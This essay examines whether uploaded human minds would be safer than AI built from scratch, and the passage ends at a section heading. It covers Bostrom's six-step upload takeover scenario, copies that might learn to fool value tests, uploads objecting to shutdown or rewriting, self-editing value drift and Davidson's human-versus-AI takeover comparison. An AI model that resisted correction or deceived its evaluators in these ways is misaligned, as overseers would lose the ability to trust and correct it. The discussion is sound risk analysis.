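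The 100,000 person-years would also not be a large amount of research by world standards, since several million people already work as researchers. The company would gain most by concentrating the work on one problem, where it could be decades ahead in theory before a competitor noticed. With 100,000 copies instead of 1,000, the total would be ten million person-years, and the company might do more research than everyone else combined. The price of computing could therefore determine whether an upload meets the risk argument's claim about ability, even if nobody ever made her more intelligent. But speed and numbers matter only if they lead to power. Similarly, according to a summary of Sotala's paper published by IEET, a technology think tank, an advantage supports a forecast of catastrophe only if it is of the right kind.

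### Would the copies work together?

The engineer's copies would get tired and bored, as she did. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how to avoid this without altering her mind. Operators save her state when she is rested and motivated, start a copy from it whenever a short job comes in, and delete the copy when the job is done. For jobs of less than about an hour, he thinks this might multiply her output severalfold. For longer jobs, the operators could save a new state once she had learned what the job required.

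This method would be hard to combine with a century of continuous thought. A copy that restarts every hour loses what she learned unless she wrote it down or the operators saved a newer state. If she runs for 100 years instead, she keeps what she learns but may also lose interest in bridges.

The method also requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who expected to survive might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved last night was no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman acknowledges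 that the survey asked about a person's successor, not about copies who exist at the same time. A thousand copies of the engineer would all remember marrying the same man, and they might disagree about which of them should live with him.

Sotala thinks AI designers might avoid such conflicts by building minds with no self-interest. IEET's summary questions whether this would be so simple, because some self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine, and even ant colonies don't cooperate perfectly.

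The blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* objects that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Copies that had adapted to different jobs might be impossible to merge, and a company that kept restarting one version of the engineer would lose much of the innovation that comes from specialising. The version with the best average performance might be worse at every job than that job's best specialist. The post accepts that copies of one trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree with each other. It mainly disputes that this would scale up to a whole civilisation, so it is less reassuring about a thousand copies in one company.

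Copies would communicate more easily at first, since they would mean the same things by the same words, but sharing skills would be harder. If one copy learned Japanese and another learned metallurgy, the company could duplicate either one, but nobody could transfer the Japanese from one to the other. An AI made of separable parts might be able to share skills this way.

### Human weaknesses

A new upload would have the same biases as the person it came from. Sotala gives the example of people who, when asked how much a company will grow over the next five years, answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. He also cites the theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, whether or not those beliefs are true. Extra time would help the engineer check her conclusions only if she realised they needed checking. An AI might not have these biases, although one trained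 on human writing could pick some of them up.

More intelligent people are less prone to some biases, including overconfidence and hindsight bias. Sotala takes this to suggest that limited mental capacity causes at least some of our errors, so enhancing an upload might reduce them.

The engineer would also benefit from her human origins, because she would start with the ordinary human ability to guess what other people want and fear. Sotala expected that an AI might start with no efficient model of human behaviour, though that contrast is weaker now that language models learn from enormous amounts of human text. The engineer might also stop understanding how unmodified people behave if she changed herself a great deal.

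### Bostrom's transcending upload

An upload gains the greatest advantage in Bostrom's scenario of a takeover by a "transcending upload". The scenario assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, and it proceeds in six steps.

1. A laboratory uploads someone, and the upload keeps that person's memories, skills, values and consciousness.
2. Someone enhances the upload by running it faster, giving it more computing resources or streamlining its architecture.
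3. Beyond a certain point, the upload can work out how to make itself more intelligent, and each new version is better at designing the next.
4. The process is so sudden that one upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at roughly the human level.
5. The upload turns its intelligence into power, for instance by inventing new technologies or perfecting designs for molecular machines.
6. If it wants to, it prevents anyone else from uploading, and the future reflects the preferences of one egoist.

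Bostrom calls this kind of outcome a "shriek", meaning that some form of life more advanced than ours exists but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. He also classes a takeover by a flawed superintelligence as a shriek. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the "bangs" as well, his term for sudden extinction. His example is a machine that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device because someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem.

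Bostrom does not list the upload among the bangs. He doesn't explain why, but even a selfish person would probably want a future with something recognisably worthwhile in it, whereas a programming mistake might leave nothing. He adds that in the worst case the upload's world would be "worse than worthless". The upload scenario is in some ways closer to a third shriek, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and builds a world around its own values. In both cases the technology works as intended, so better programming would not prevent the harm. This is another reason to list the upload separately from flawed superintelligence.

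Steps 3 and 4 are the most doubtful. In step 3, the upload has to improve a brain that perhaps no one understands, including her. Step 4 is doubtful because a laboratory that could make one upload could probably make several, and competitors might copy an enhancement soon after it appeared. But an upload running at 100 times human speed with a three-month lead would experience those three months as 25 years.

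### Improving a brain nobody understands

A mind built from scratch might find it easier to improve itself than an upload would. Sotala imagines an AI that reads a paper describing a better version of one of its algorithms and replaces the old one. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms made computers roughly 43,000 times faster at one production-planning problem, and better hardware multiplied that gain by roughly 1,000, for a total speedup of about 43 million times. An AI might also design entirely new abilities, such as a sense that lets it perceive computer code the way we see objects. Sotala assumes that designers could make an AI easy to understand and that it could read its own design documents. Today's language models don't fit this description well, since their abilities come from training, but their makers can still improve the training process.

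Trial and error could improve uploads. Shulman describes altering an emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, then testing thousands or millions of altered copies. The operators would keep the best performers as templates for the next generation, delete the rest, and repeat. Animal breeders improved their stock in much the same way long before anyone knew about genes.

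Suppose each round tests 10,000 altered copies of the engineer. Nearly all score lower than the mind they were copied from, but the best scores 1 percent higher. If every round went as well, the score would double after 70 rounds. With copies running at 100 times human speed, a test that takes one month of their time lasts about seven hours, so the whole programme takes three weeks. If the operators tested each copy for a year of its own time, to catch problems that develop slowly, the programme would take more than eight months. Either version needs a million times as much computing power as one upload running in real time. Shulman expects most alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, so either version would also produce hundreds of thousands of damaged copies.

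Selecting for ability could also cause value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed. The operators keep any alteration that improves test performance, whatever its side effects. Suppose one alteration makes the engineer miss her husband less. She is less distracted, scores higher and becomes the template for the next round. No one intended to weaken her attachment to him, and no one would notice unless they tested for it. If each round weakened the attachment by 2 percent, the change would be too small to detect between rounds, but less than a quarter of the attachment would remain after 70 rounds.

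The operators could test for values as well. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. They could also keep an unaltered copy of the original engineer and compare every new version with her, so that small changes could not accumulate unnoticed. But an alteration that made a copy better at guessing what the testers wanted would improve its results on both kinds of test. Slower rounds would give the improved copies time to look for safer ways to continue, though the operators might find it difficult to accept the delay if a competitor was using the same method.

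### Can anyone keep improving an emulation?

Some rounds of modification may bring no gain. Brains did not evolve to be easy to edit, and a change that helps one ability may damage another that relies on the same cells. People can live well after losing large parts of their brains, which suggests that an emulation might survive many alterations, but tolerating damage is easier than becoming more intelligent. Sotala discusses the possibility that intelligence is like a Swiss army knife, a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. If so, improving it would be slow for any digital mind, and slower for an emulation, which nobody designed.

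Selection by small changes could also get stuck. An engineer who improves a bridge by adjusting one beam at a time will eventually reach a design that every small adjustment makes worse, even if a completely different design would be better. Chalmers mentions that human minds might already be at such a point, with no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones, though he doesn't find this very plausible. Returns might also diminish. If the first improvement in capability were 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

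Chalmers has a more basic doubt about emulation. He calls a method extendible if it "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems", and uses this idea to argue that soon after people create human-level AI, they will create AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon be able to extend that method.
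3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

Chalmers argues that AI+ will come soon after AI, unless something prevents it. His second and third premises follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on the first, that AI will be produced by such a method. Machine learning seems to be extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Biological reproduction isn't, since, as Chalmers notes, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a person is no more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that emulation alone will not produce AI+ and that another method will have to supplement it.

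He also thinks that emulation would make such a method easier to find. Uploads on faster hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than living researchers could. People might learn to modify emulations, or use them to discover how thinking works. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers suggests that brute-force emulation could come first, and that understanding could follow once it was easy to experiment on the emulation. He adds that the first step beyond human intelligence requires only a small, finite improvement, because more intelligent systems would then find new methods themselves. A few successful rounds of selection might therefore be enough, even if selection soon stopped working. Uploads might also build the first AI+ from scratch, in which case the risk would come from the mind they built.

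Speed and numbers might even make much of this unnecessary. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, but in the same reply he asks readers to imagine a being that could match, in one second, five years of work by the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses. It would be far beyond us even if its algorithms were no better than ours. Fitting five years of thought into one second means thinking about 158 million times faster than a person. Hundreds of uploads running at 100 times human speed would need 18 days for the same amount of thought. The original project also had to build reactors and enrichment plants, and faster thinking would have shortened that work much less.

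## Would a mind that began as human have safer values than one built from scratch?

An upload of a decent person would probably have safer values than an AI whose makers got its goals wrong, but perhaps not safer than one whose makers got them right. The upload would already care about other people, whereas an AI's makers have to instil that concern. But the upload would also have human ambition and spite, and no human has ever been able to think as fast as an upload could, or to make copies of themselves.

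### What a copy would inherit

A bridge engineer cares whether her bridges kill anyone. A faithful upload of her would care too, because it would include whatever in her brain produces that concern. Nobody would have to define harm for her or reward her for avoiding it. The makers of an AI built from scratch have to do something like this, and they may find out too late that they rewarded only the appearance of concern.

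Human ethics depends on particular brain structures that evolved in particular surroundings, so Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) expect a new mind to resemble ours only if its makers base it on the human model. In *Minds Like Ours*, Shanahan argues that an AI engineered from first principles would be hard to control because it would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict. Its makers could instead aim for a human-like AI, most obviously by basing it on the brain's architecture, though Shanahan warns that this approach has difficulties of its own. Uploading is the most extreme form of this approach.

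The engineer would keep her moral habits, such as refusing to forge a safety certificate even if the forgery got a good bridge built sooner. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI's safety depends mainly on refusals like this one, and much less on whether it shares our long-term aims. A mind with slightly wrong aims can still be safe if it won't deceive people or seize control to achieve them. He observes that people don't perfectly share one another's values either, yet they aren't trying to kill everyone.

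He also observes, less reassuringly, that people generally resist death and brainwashing. As a faithful copy of a person, the upload would probably object for the same reasons if the laboratory tried to switch her off or rewrite her values. The makers of an AI can at least try to train it to accept such correction.

Sharing human concepts no longer looks like a third advantage for uploads, because language models learn what people mean by honesty and harm early in their training. Carlsmith thinks this early knowledge makes such concepts more likely to shape an AI's motives, though he still expects those motives to be partly alien. But a system can understand honesty without being honest, and an upload would still have the advantage of caring about honesty and harm as well as understanding them.

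That might not be enough if she could reshape the whole world. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a mind pursuing slightly wrong long-term values with extreme force would create a world almost worthless to us, even if its motives were human-like with minor flaws. A decent engineer with a firm plan for everyone's future could therefore be more dangerous than one without such a plan.

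### Fang and talon

The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had hoped to conclude that enhancing people would be clearly safer than building AI, but in *Technological Singularity* (1993) he reports that he could not. He writes that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as a matter of life and death, although much of that deadliness may be unnecessary in a world where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. He suggests that a creature built "de novo" might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon". Vinge was discussing enhanced people, but a faithful upload would inherit the same evolved tendencies.

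Evolution may also have distorted the values people are proud of. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, examines arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in ways that undermine them. Suppose the engineer feels that her own countrymen matter more than foreigners. If she feels this only because ancestors who favoured their own group left more descendants, the feeling is poor evidence that her countrymen do matter more. Dale and Saad add that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. This worry is stronger for uploads, because an AI's makers could try to leave out the preferences they are ashamed of, while a faithful copy would contain all of them.

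Vinge's suggestion is tentative, and it favours the new mind only if its designers can choose what to put in. Evolution produced affection and a sense of fairness as well as aggression, and a mind built from scratch could lack all of these. Bostrom's system that calculates digits of pi has no aggression, but it would still have reasons to take over other people's computers. Today's language models are also not entirely "de novo" in Vinge's sense, because they learn from text written by humans, who have the evolutionary history that worried him.

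A 2016 Econlib post replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI not being "automatically nice" is a flimsy reason for worry, because no creature or species is, including humanity. It's true that humans aren't automatically nice, but they can live together partly because no one person is much more powerful than all the others.

### Would greater intelligence make a mind kinder?

If intelligence led to kindness, the starting values of an upload or an AI would not matter much. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways this might happen and argue that they are insufficient or unlikely to work in an AI unless its makers plan for them. JoshuaFox (2012) gives much of the reasoning in *Benevolence*, a wiki entry on the same argument.

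1. Helping people might serve the mind's other goals. People often cooperate because they expect something in return or want a good reputation. This works between parties of roughly equal power, but a far more intelligent mind would not need to care about the rewards and punishments that people could offer.
2. The mind might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, because others trust an agent more when they can see that its kindness is genuine. But a mind that doesn't need people gains little from their trust, and pretence would be cheaper unless they could read its motives.
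3. The mind might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Immanuel Kant described a moral shift of this kind in people, but a powerful AI would have the reason Bostrom gave to protect the goals it already had.

These objections are weaker against an upload who already values human welfare. She doesn't need a route to benevolence, and the reasoning in the third objection gives her a motive to keep the concern she has. But greater intelligence would not make a selfish upload kinder. Much ordinary decency may also depend on the first route. An engineer who has always been honest because dishonest engineers lose their licences might stop once nobody could take hers away. Her colleagues may never have had a chance to learn whether she valued honesty itself or only feared losing her licence.

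Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, responds to a talk in which Fox used people's treatment of horses as an example. Cannon points to the growing animal rights movement, whose members care about creatures that can neither reward nor punish them. He also doubts that a superintelligence would be free of the competing goals that lead people to change their minds about what matters. Both objections draw on human psychology, so they apply more strongly to an upload than to an AI. Even for an upload they are far from conclusive, since people still kill tens of billions of farm animals a year.

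Moral knowledge might make a mind safe even if self-interest can't. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral facts and learning to respond to other facts depend on each other, citing as part of his evidence that psychopaths have some cognitive deficits. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that a mind could be excellent at working out what it ought to do and have no wish to do it. He also considers the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without some motive to avoid it. About 41 percent of specialists accepted or leaned towards this view in a 2020 survey. It implies that a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone would not have been making sincere moral judgements, which Dung says "is not comforting".

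Dung allows that people and machines may differ in how their goals relate to their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI, engineers specify a reward and the system gets better at earning it, more or less whatever the reward is for, so its goals and ability come from separate sources. Human goals may be more closely tied to reasoning, in which case an upload who thought longer and better might improve morally. The connection must be loose, though, since some intelligent people are thoroughly callous.

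Even moral improvement might not protect us. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) argues that a mind able to take every creature's perspective would have no special friendliness towards humans, and finds it unclear why such a mind, if benevolent, would want us to go on living in our present form. An upload that came to sympathise with all animals might see meat-eaters much as we see slave-owners.

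### The wrong person or a bad copy

A mind that began as human could still end up with unsafe values in four ways. A laboratory might upload a bad or unsuitable person, or copy the person inaccurately. Power and isolation might change a decent person after she is uploaded, or she might change herself.

The egoist in Bostrom's takeover scenario is a bad person, but a much more likeable person could also be unsuitable for uploading. A brilliant surgeon, for example, might have saved thousands of lives by trusting her own judgement over a committee's. That habit does good in an operating theatre, where her mistakes harm one patient at a time and the hospital can dismiss her, but it would be alarming in a mind that could act before any committee could meet. Present scanning methods also require a dead brain, so the first volunteers might mostly be dying people. Many would be admirable, but some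 would agree to almost anything for a chance to go on living.

An inaccurate copy might be harder to recognise than a bad person. Neurologists have described patients who kept their memory and general intelligence after damage to the front of the brain but became reckless or indifferent to others. An emulation with an error in the corresponding circuits could remember every bridge and answer questions about ethics as well as the engineer ever did. It would roughly resemble the people Dung describes, whom philosophers call amoralists, who understand morality well enough to advise others but are unmoved by it. A laboratory that tested only the copy's memory and skill would miss the error, though the engineer's husband might notice it sooner than the technicians. The risk would also grow if the builders used machine learning to fill gaps in the scan, because the added parts could seem right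 without matching her brain.

In this respect an upload could be worse than an AI. Engineers who train an AI know they have to check its values, but the staff of an uploading laboratory might assume that the person's values had been copied correctly along with the rest of the mind.

### Power and isolation

Tyrants may behave badly because power changes people or because cruel people seek power. These explanations are hard to separate using history, but experimenters can separate them by assigning power themselves. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had people play games for real money. A leader decided how much to pay herself and her followers, and could make choices that paid her more but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders made more of these selfish choices when they had more followers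 and when they had more options. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. More honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The same team ran both experiments, and some findings in the psychology of power have failed to replicate. In a well-known 2010 study of 42 people, holding an expansive "power pose" appeared to raise testosterone and willingness to take risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015, the participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour did not change. Bendahan's leaders had real control over other people's money, so this failed replication doesn't refute that result. Still, a laboratory game is very different from the situation of an upload whom nobody can dismiss. The experiments give us reason to worry that power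 would change the engineer, but we can't use them to estimate how much.

Her isolation would have no close precedent either. If the upload runs at 100 times human speed and her husband takes ten seconds to answer a question, she waits for what feels like almost 17 minutes. She could slow down to talk with him, but she would then give up the speed that made her valuable to the company. Her only companions at full speed would be other uploads, copies of herself and AI systems. Ordinary people stay decent in large part because of how the people around them react each day, and the upload would go without those reactions for most of her waking life.

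### Situations no human has faced

Even a good person with good company could be guided poorly by her values. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, compares human values to a machine-learning program that recognises photographs. The program can do well on pictures like those it learned from but fail on unfamiliar ones, and someone can search for a tiny alteration that makes it misread a picture. Wei Dai suspects that human values have the same weaknesses. We acquired them in a narrow range of circumstances, and outside that range our judgements may be close to random. A false but extremely persuasive argument could mislead us just as the altered picture misleads the program.

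In one of his examples, a player discovers that creatures who seem able to feel have evolved inside a computer game. May she shut the game down? Does it matter whether she saves it first, if she never means to resume it? If two identical copies are running, may she stop one? She can't be sure that leaving everything on is the safe choice, because the computers might have supported something better.

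The engineer's upload would face such questions about herself almost immediately. For example, she would have to decide whether the company may delete a copy of her who has lived for an afternoon. Her moral instincts come from a life in which everyone she met had one body and could die only once.

Critics of the comparison answer that people, unlike image classifiers, can notice that a situation is strange and stop to reason about it. They add that human reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Wei Dai replies that reasoning also goes wrong, often for long periods. Others trust instinct more than reasoning. If a grand theory of society required killing a whole class of people, they would follow the gut feeling that this is wrong. Wei Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other, though both can err in the same direction.

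An AI that learned its values from people could have all these weaknesses too, so his point doesn't by itself favour either kind of mind. He thinks designers of a new mind have the opportunity to plan for unfamiliar situations from the start. He has also suggested that an AI might take its guidance from emulated people who live with other people in a safe, familiar virtual world where nobody can manipulate them. This would protect them from corruption, but they might misjudge the lives of people outside. An upload who ran companies or invented weapons would not have this protection.

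### A chain of small edits

Sotala lists the ability to modify one's own motives as an advantage of digital minds. It is also the most likely way for an upload to lose values that had survived everything else. Suppose the engineer's upload edits herself carefully and in good faith, adopting an edit only if she approves of the version of herself it would produce.

1. She turns off tiredness. Her original self would gladly have agreed.
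2. She shortens grief, which used to stop her working for weeks.
3. Distress at strangers' misfortunes now seems to her much like the grief she was glad to lose, so she reduces that as well.
4. People outside object to some of her plans. Their distress no longer troubles her much, and she stops giving weight to any objection that contains no new information.
5. She deletes the unedited copy of herself that she had kept for comparison, because she can't see what it is for.

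The original engineer would have refused the fourth edit, but nobody asked her. The later version of her who approved it had already lost part of the concern that would have made her refuse.

A stricter rule would not necessarily help. Suppose the upload tests each new version of herself on 100 yes-or-no moral questions and accepts it only if it agrees with her on at least 99. If each edit reverses a different answer, the hundredth version will disagree with the original on all 100 questions, even though each version agreed with the one before on 99. If each edit instead reverses one answer at random, some answers may flip back. The expected agreement with the original after n edits is then (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, or about 57 percent after 100 edits, compared with 50 percent for answers chosen by coin toss.

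One remedy is to keep the original and require her approval for every edit. This would have stopped the chain at the fourth step, but she might not understand the later proposals, and she would also block changes for the better. Someone born in 1800 with a veto over her own moral development might have kept opinions that we find appalling. A comment on *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. Vinge thought that a mind that never grew would seem like a tape loop after a few thousand years, but that a mind that grew enough might have little fellow-feeling for the person it had been.

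An AI with a single clear goal might be less prone to this kind of drift, because it would have a reason to reject the first edit that weakened the goal. Bostrom noticed that people are vague about their own values. That vagueness would make an upload easier to corrupt gradually, though perhaps also easier to persuade that she had made a mistake. The AI's more stable goal would be an advantage only if the goal were a good one.

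### Is a human ruler better than an AI ruler?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively leans towards thinking that a person who used AI to seize the world would be worse than an AI that seized it for itself. He calls the piece a rough research note.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution rewarded selfishness when people could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. AI companies try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI's actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than parents can watch a child's. Davidson found the chatbots of the time nicer and more honest than most people. He therefore expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

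But the minds that seize power won't be average ones. We know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value, and this wider uncertainty matters a great deal when we consider only the worst cases. Suppose we could score values on a scale where higher is better. People average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and only minds that score below 30 seize power. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the people who seize power will average about 26 and the AI systems that do so about 18, even though AI systems score higher overall.

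Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because whether a mind seizes power depends more on its respect for law and its willingness to accept correction than on its long-term goals. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to produce that respect, though it might still have given the AI a fairly good idea of what to do with the world. He also doubts that AI systems will care about things wholly alien to us.

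Humans who seize power are self-selected, and Davidson expects a person who takes over the world to be high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. He thinks such a person is more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful, and might make catastrophic errors that a more competent AI would avoid. He concedes that a secure ruler would have less to gain from cruelty, and that future AI systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, which reward finishing the job and do little to encourage kindness.

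Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed much of this. One thinks Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it turns out to be hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to seize power and how bad its values will be if it does. Another points to systems that learned a different goal from the one their trainers intended, such as a program meant to identify tumours that learned to identify the rulers in the photographs. Researchers were able to find that mistake, but the commenter doubts that the mistaken goals of more complex systems will be as easy to recognise.

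The same commenter argues that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that and most of what people want involves other people. Even a dictator who wants everyone to cower needs other people alive. One reply is that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. Without that need, Hitler might have killed nearly everyone, and a future dictator might find AI companions more satisfying than human ones. Those who disagree answer that survivors can hope for a better regime later, while extinction is permanent. This seems to be the strongest argument on the human side, though it depends on the dictator eventually losing power.

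Experiments with older language models offer some support for Davidson's view of the average case. In one, quoted by a reader of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 percent for people. Each player in this game gains by betraying the other. In another experiment, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying each other. As the same reader points out, the models had nothing to win or lose, so the results reveal little about what an AI would do with the world at stake.

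An upload who seized power would combine features of both of Davidson's rulers. She could be as vengeful as any human dictator, and the same selection would apply, since an upload who wanted to rule the world would not be typical. She would have more time to think than a living dictator and might make fewer foolish mistakes. But the strongest argument for preferring a human ruler would be weaker in her case, because an upload who doesn't eat or breathe and has many copies of herself for company has less need of living humans.

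### Choosing the first upload

If so much depends on who is uploaded, it makes sense to choose that person carefully. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They draw on the selection of astronauts, Supreme Court justices and donors to the Human Genome Project, and propose three stages. First, volunteers from anywhere in the world would apply, and the project would reject those who failed basic requirements. Second, the rest would take tests of personality, values and intelligence. Third, a small group would live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could judge them by more than how they appeared on paper.

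Feygin and colleagues would select candidates between 21 and 65 who are compassionate, averse to conflict and consistently happy with their lives, and who care about the welfare of all people and little about power. They would exclude anyone with a conviction for violent crime, significant brain damage or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including narcissistic and antisocial personality disorders. They would also exclude the project's own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

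Screening would help keep out bad or unsuitable people, but how much would depend on who applied. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1 percent of them would abuse great power. If the tests catch 90 percent of these and wrongly reject 10 percent of the others, 10 dangerous applicants pass along with 8,910 safe ones, or about one in 900. If the prospect of immortality and superhuman ability attracts so many of the wrong people that 20 percent of applicants are dangerous, 200 dangerous applicants would pass the same tests along with 7,200 safe ones, or one in 37. And 90 percent is optimistic, because no applicant would have held that kind of power and the most dangerous would have the strongest reason to hide what they wanted. A long stay together would make pretending harder, but it would show only how people behave while others are judging them.

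Some of the criteria also conflict with safety. Feygin and colleagues favour people who value achievement and independent thought, because these values are associated with a sense of wellbeing. Such people make good researchers, but they might also be quick to improve themselves and slow to accept correction.

The plan does little about the other three ways of failing. It assumes a perfect copy, so it offers no protection against an inaccurate one. It selects people by how they behave before they have power, but in Bendahan's experiments even honest leaders were not immune to power's effects. A good character at the start would not stop a chain of edits, each of which a thoughtful person might approve. Feygin and colleagues also think it highly probable that an immortal, superintelligent upload would eventually turn malicious, which is hard to reconcile with much confidence in selection.

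They would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that a single rogue could do less harm. But with the one-in-37 chance above, a team of ten independently chosen people has about a 24 percent chance of including at least one dangerous member. The team is safer than a single upload only if the other members would notice the danger in time and could stop it.

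## What could go wrong in a world of many uploads?

Even if everyone who uploaded was decent, every copy was accurate and no tyrant took power, a large population of uploads could do great harm. Copies could push wages below what a living person needs to survive. Competition could favour uploads who care about little except work. States might have less to fear from war, and thieves who broke into a data centre could fill it with their own workers. AI built from scratch could cause most of these harms too.

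### Wages when workers can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she thought the copy would find life worth living, which would require only enough income for some minimum standard of living. The copy could even start life owing money for her hardware, as long as she expected to earn enough to repay it. While wages stay above the minimum, someone can profit by making another copy, and each new copy pushes wages down a little. If only a few lawyers agreed to be copied, but too many to conspire to keep wages up, the wage would still fall to about the lowest that any of them would accept.

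Suppose 100,000 bridge engineers each earn $100,000 a year, and running an upload costs $10,000 a year. Suppose also that the wage halves whenever the number of engineers quadruples.

| Engineers at work | Wage for each | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $10 billion |
| 400,000 | $50,000 | $20 billion |
| 2.5 million | $20,000 | $50 billion |
| 10 million | $10,000 | $100 billion |

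Copying stops at 10 million engineers, when the wage just covers the cost of the hardware. Engineers together earn ten times as much as before, but a living engineer earns $10,000, which may not cover food and rent. If the price of computing then halves, the number of engineers rises to 40 million and the wage falls to $5,000. A different assumption about demand would change the number of engineers but not the wage at which copying stops, which depends on the cost of running a copy and the minimum the copies will accept on top of that.

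In Hanson's scenario, total wealth would rise, and living people who owned a reasonable share of it could stop working and still grow richer. A person with no savings would still have nothing. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world economy that might double every few weeks. If it doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times larger after a year, and $1,000 in a fund that kept pace would have become about $4 million.

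Hanson therefore advises people to spread their wealth across many kinds of asset, and even to sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares. He admits that many won't do so and may later demand that politicians fix the mistake. In that case he would rather governments tax uploads than ban them, though he notes that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

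*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest blog post in Scientific American, argues that this is too optimistic. It says that uploads that think so fast would probably find a way to take living people's income, and that without some kind of welfare the living would die out. Hanson considered a violent version of this worry in 1994. He asked why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight, and answered that blond people might be next and that some of the short people's best friends are tall. He would therefore let uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and thinks it unwise to treat them as property or tax them especially heavily.

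His comparison is less reassuring once one group no longer needs the other. Tall people do a good share of the world's work, but living people in his economy would do very little work and collect a great deal of the income. Uploads might respect living people's claims to that income because they would depend on the same property laws. But they could also take the money without a revolt, by voting for a tax on shareholders who don't work.

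Voting would be a problem. If each copy had a vote, anyone who could afford enough hardware could buy an election. If each family of copies shared one vote, millions of people with separate lives would have almost no say. Hanson thinks that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue more broadly, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that current human norms won't always suit digital minds, whether uploaded or built from scratch, because they are so different from us. AI built from scratch would raise the same voting problem only if the law gave it votes, and legislators would probably find it easier to refuse votes to a chatbot than to an uploaded person.

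Other critics doubt the whole forecast. A review on Econlib (2016) accepts uploading for the sake of argument but still finds that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* "isn't very rigorous". Fitch's interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, reports that he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. These doubts matter more for his detailed picture of upload life than for the argument about wages, which needs only cheap copying, open competition and a few willing workers.

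A more damaging objection is that AI may take the jobs before uploads can. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that AI researchers with 20 years in the field typically told him they had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in that time. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. Progress has since been far faster. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that uploads are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

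Suppose an AI can do the engineer's job on a ten-thousandth of the hardware, for $1 a year. The wage would fall far below $10,000, no employer would run an upload, and both her copies and her living colleagues would lose their livelihoods. AI built from scratch would therefore lower wages even further than uploads would, and Hanson recommends the same precautions to people who expect AI first. Uploads would add poor workers who were once people, including millions of copies of the engineer who remember earning $100,000.

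### When competition selects what people care about

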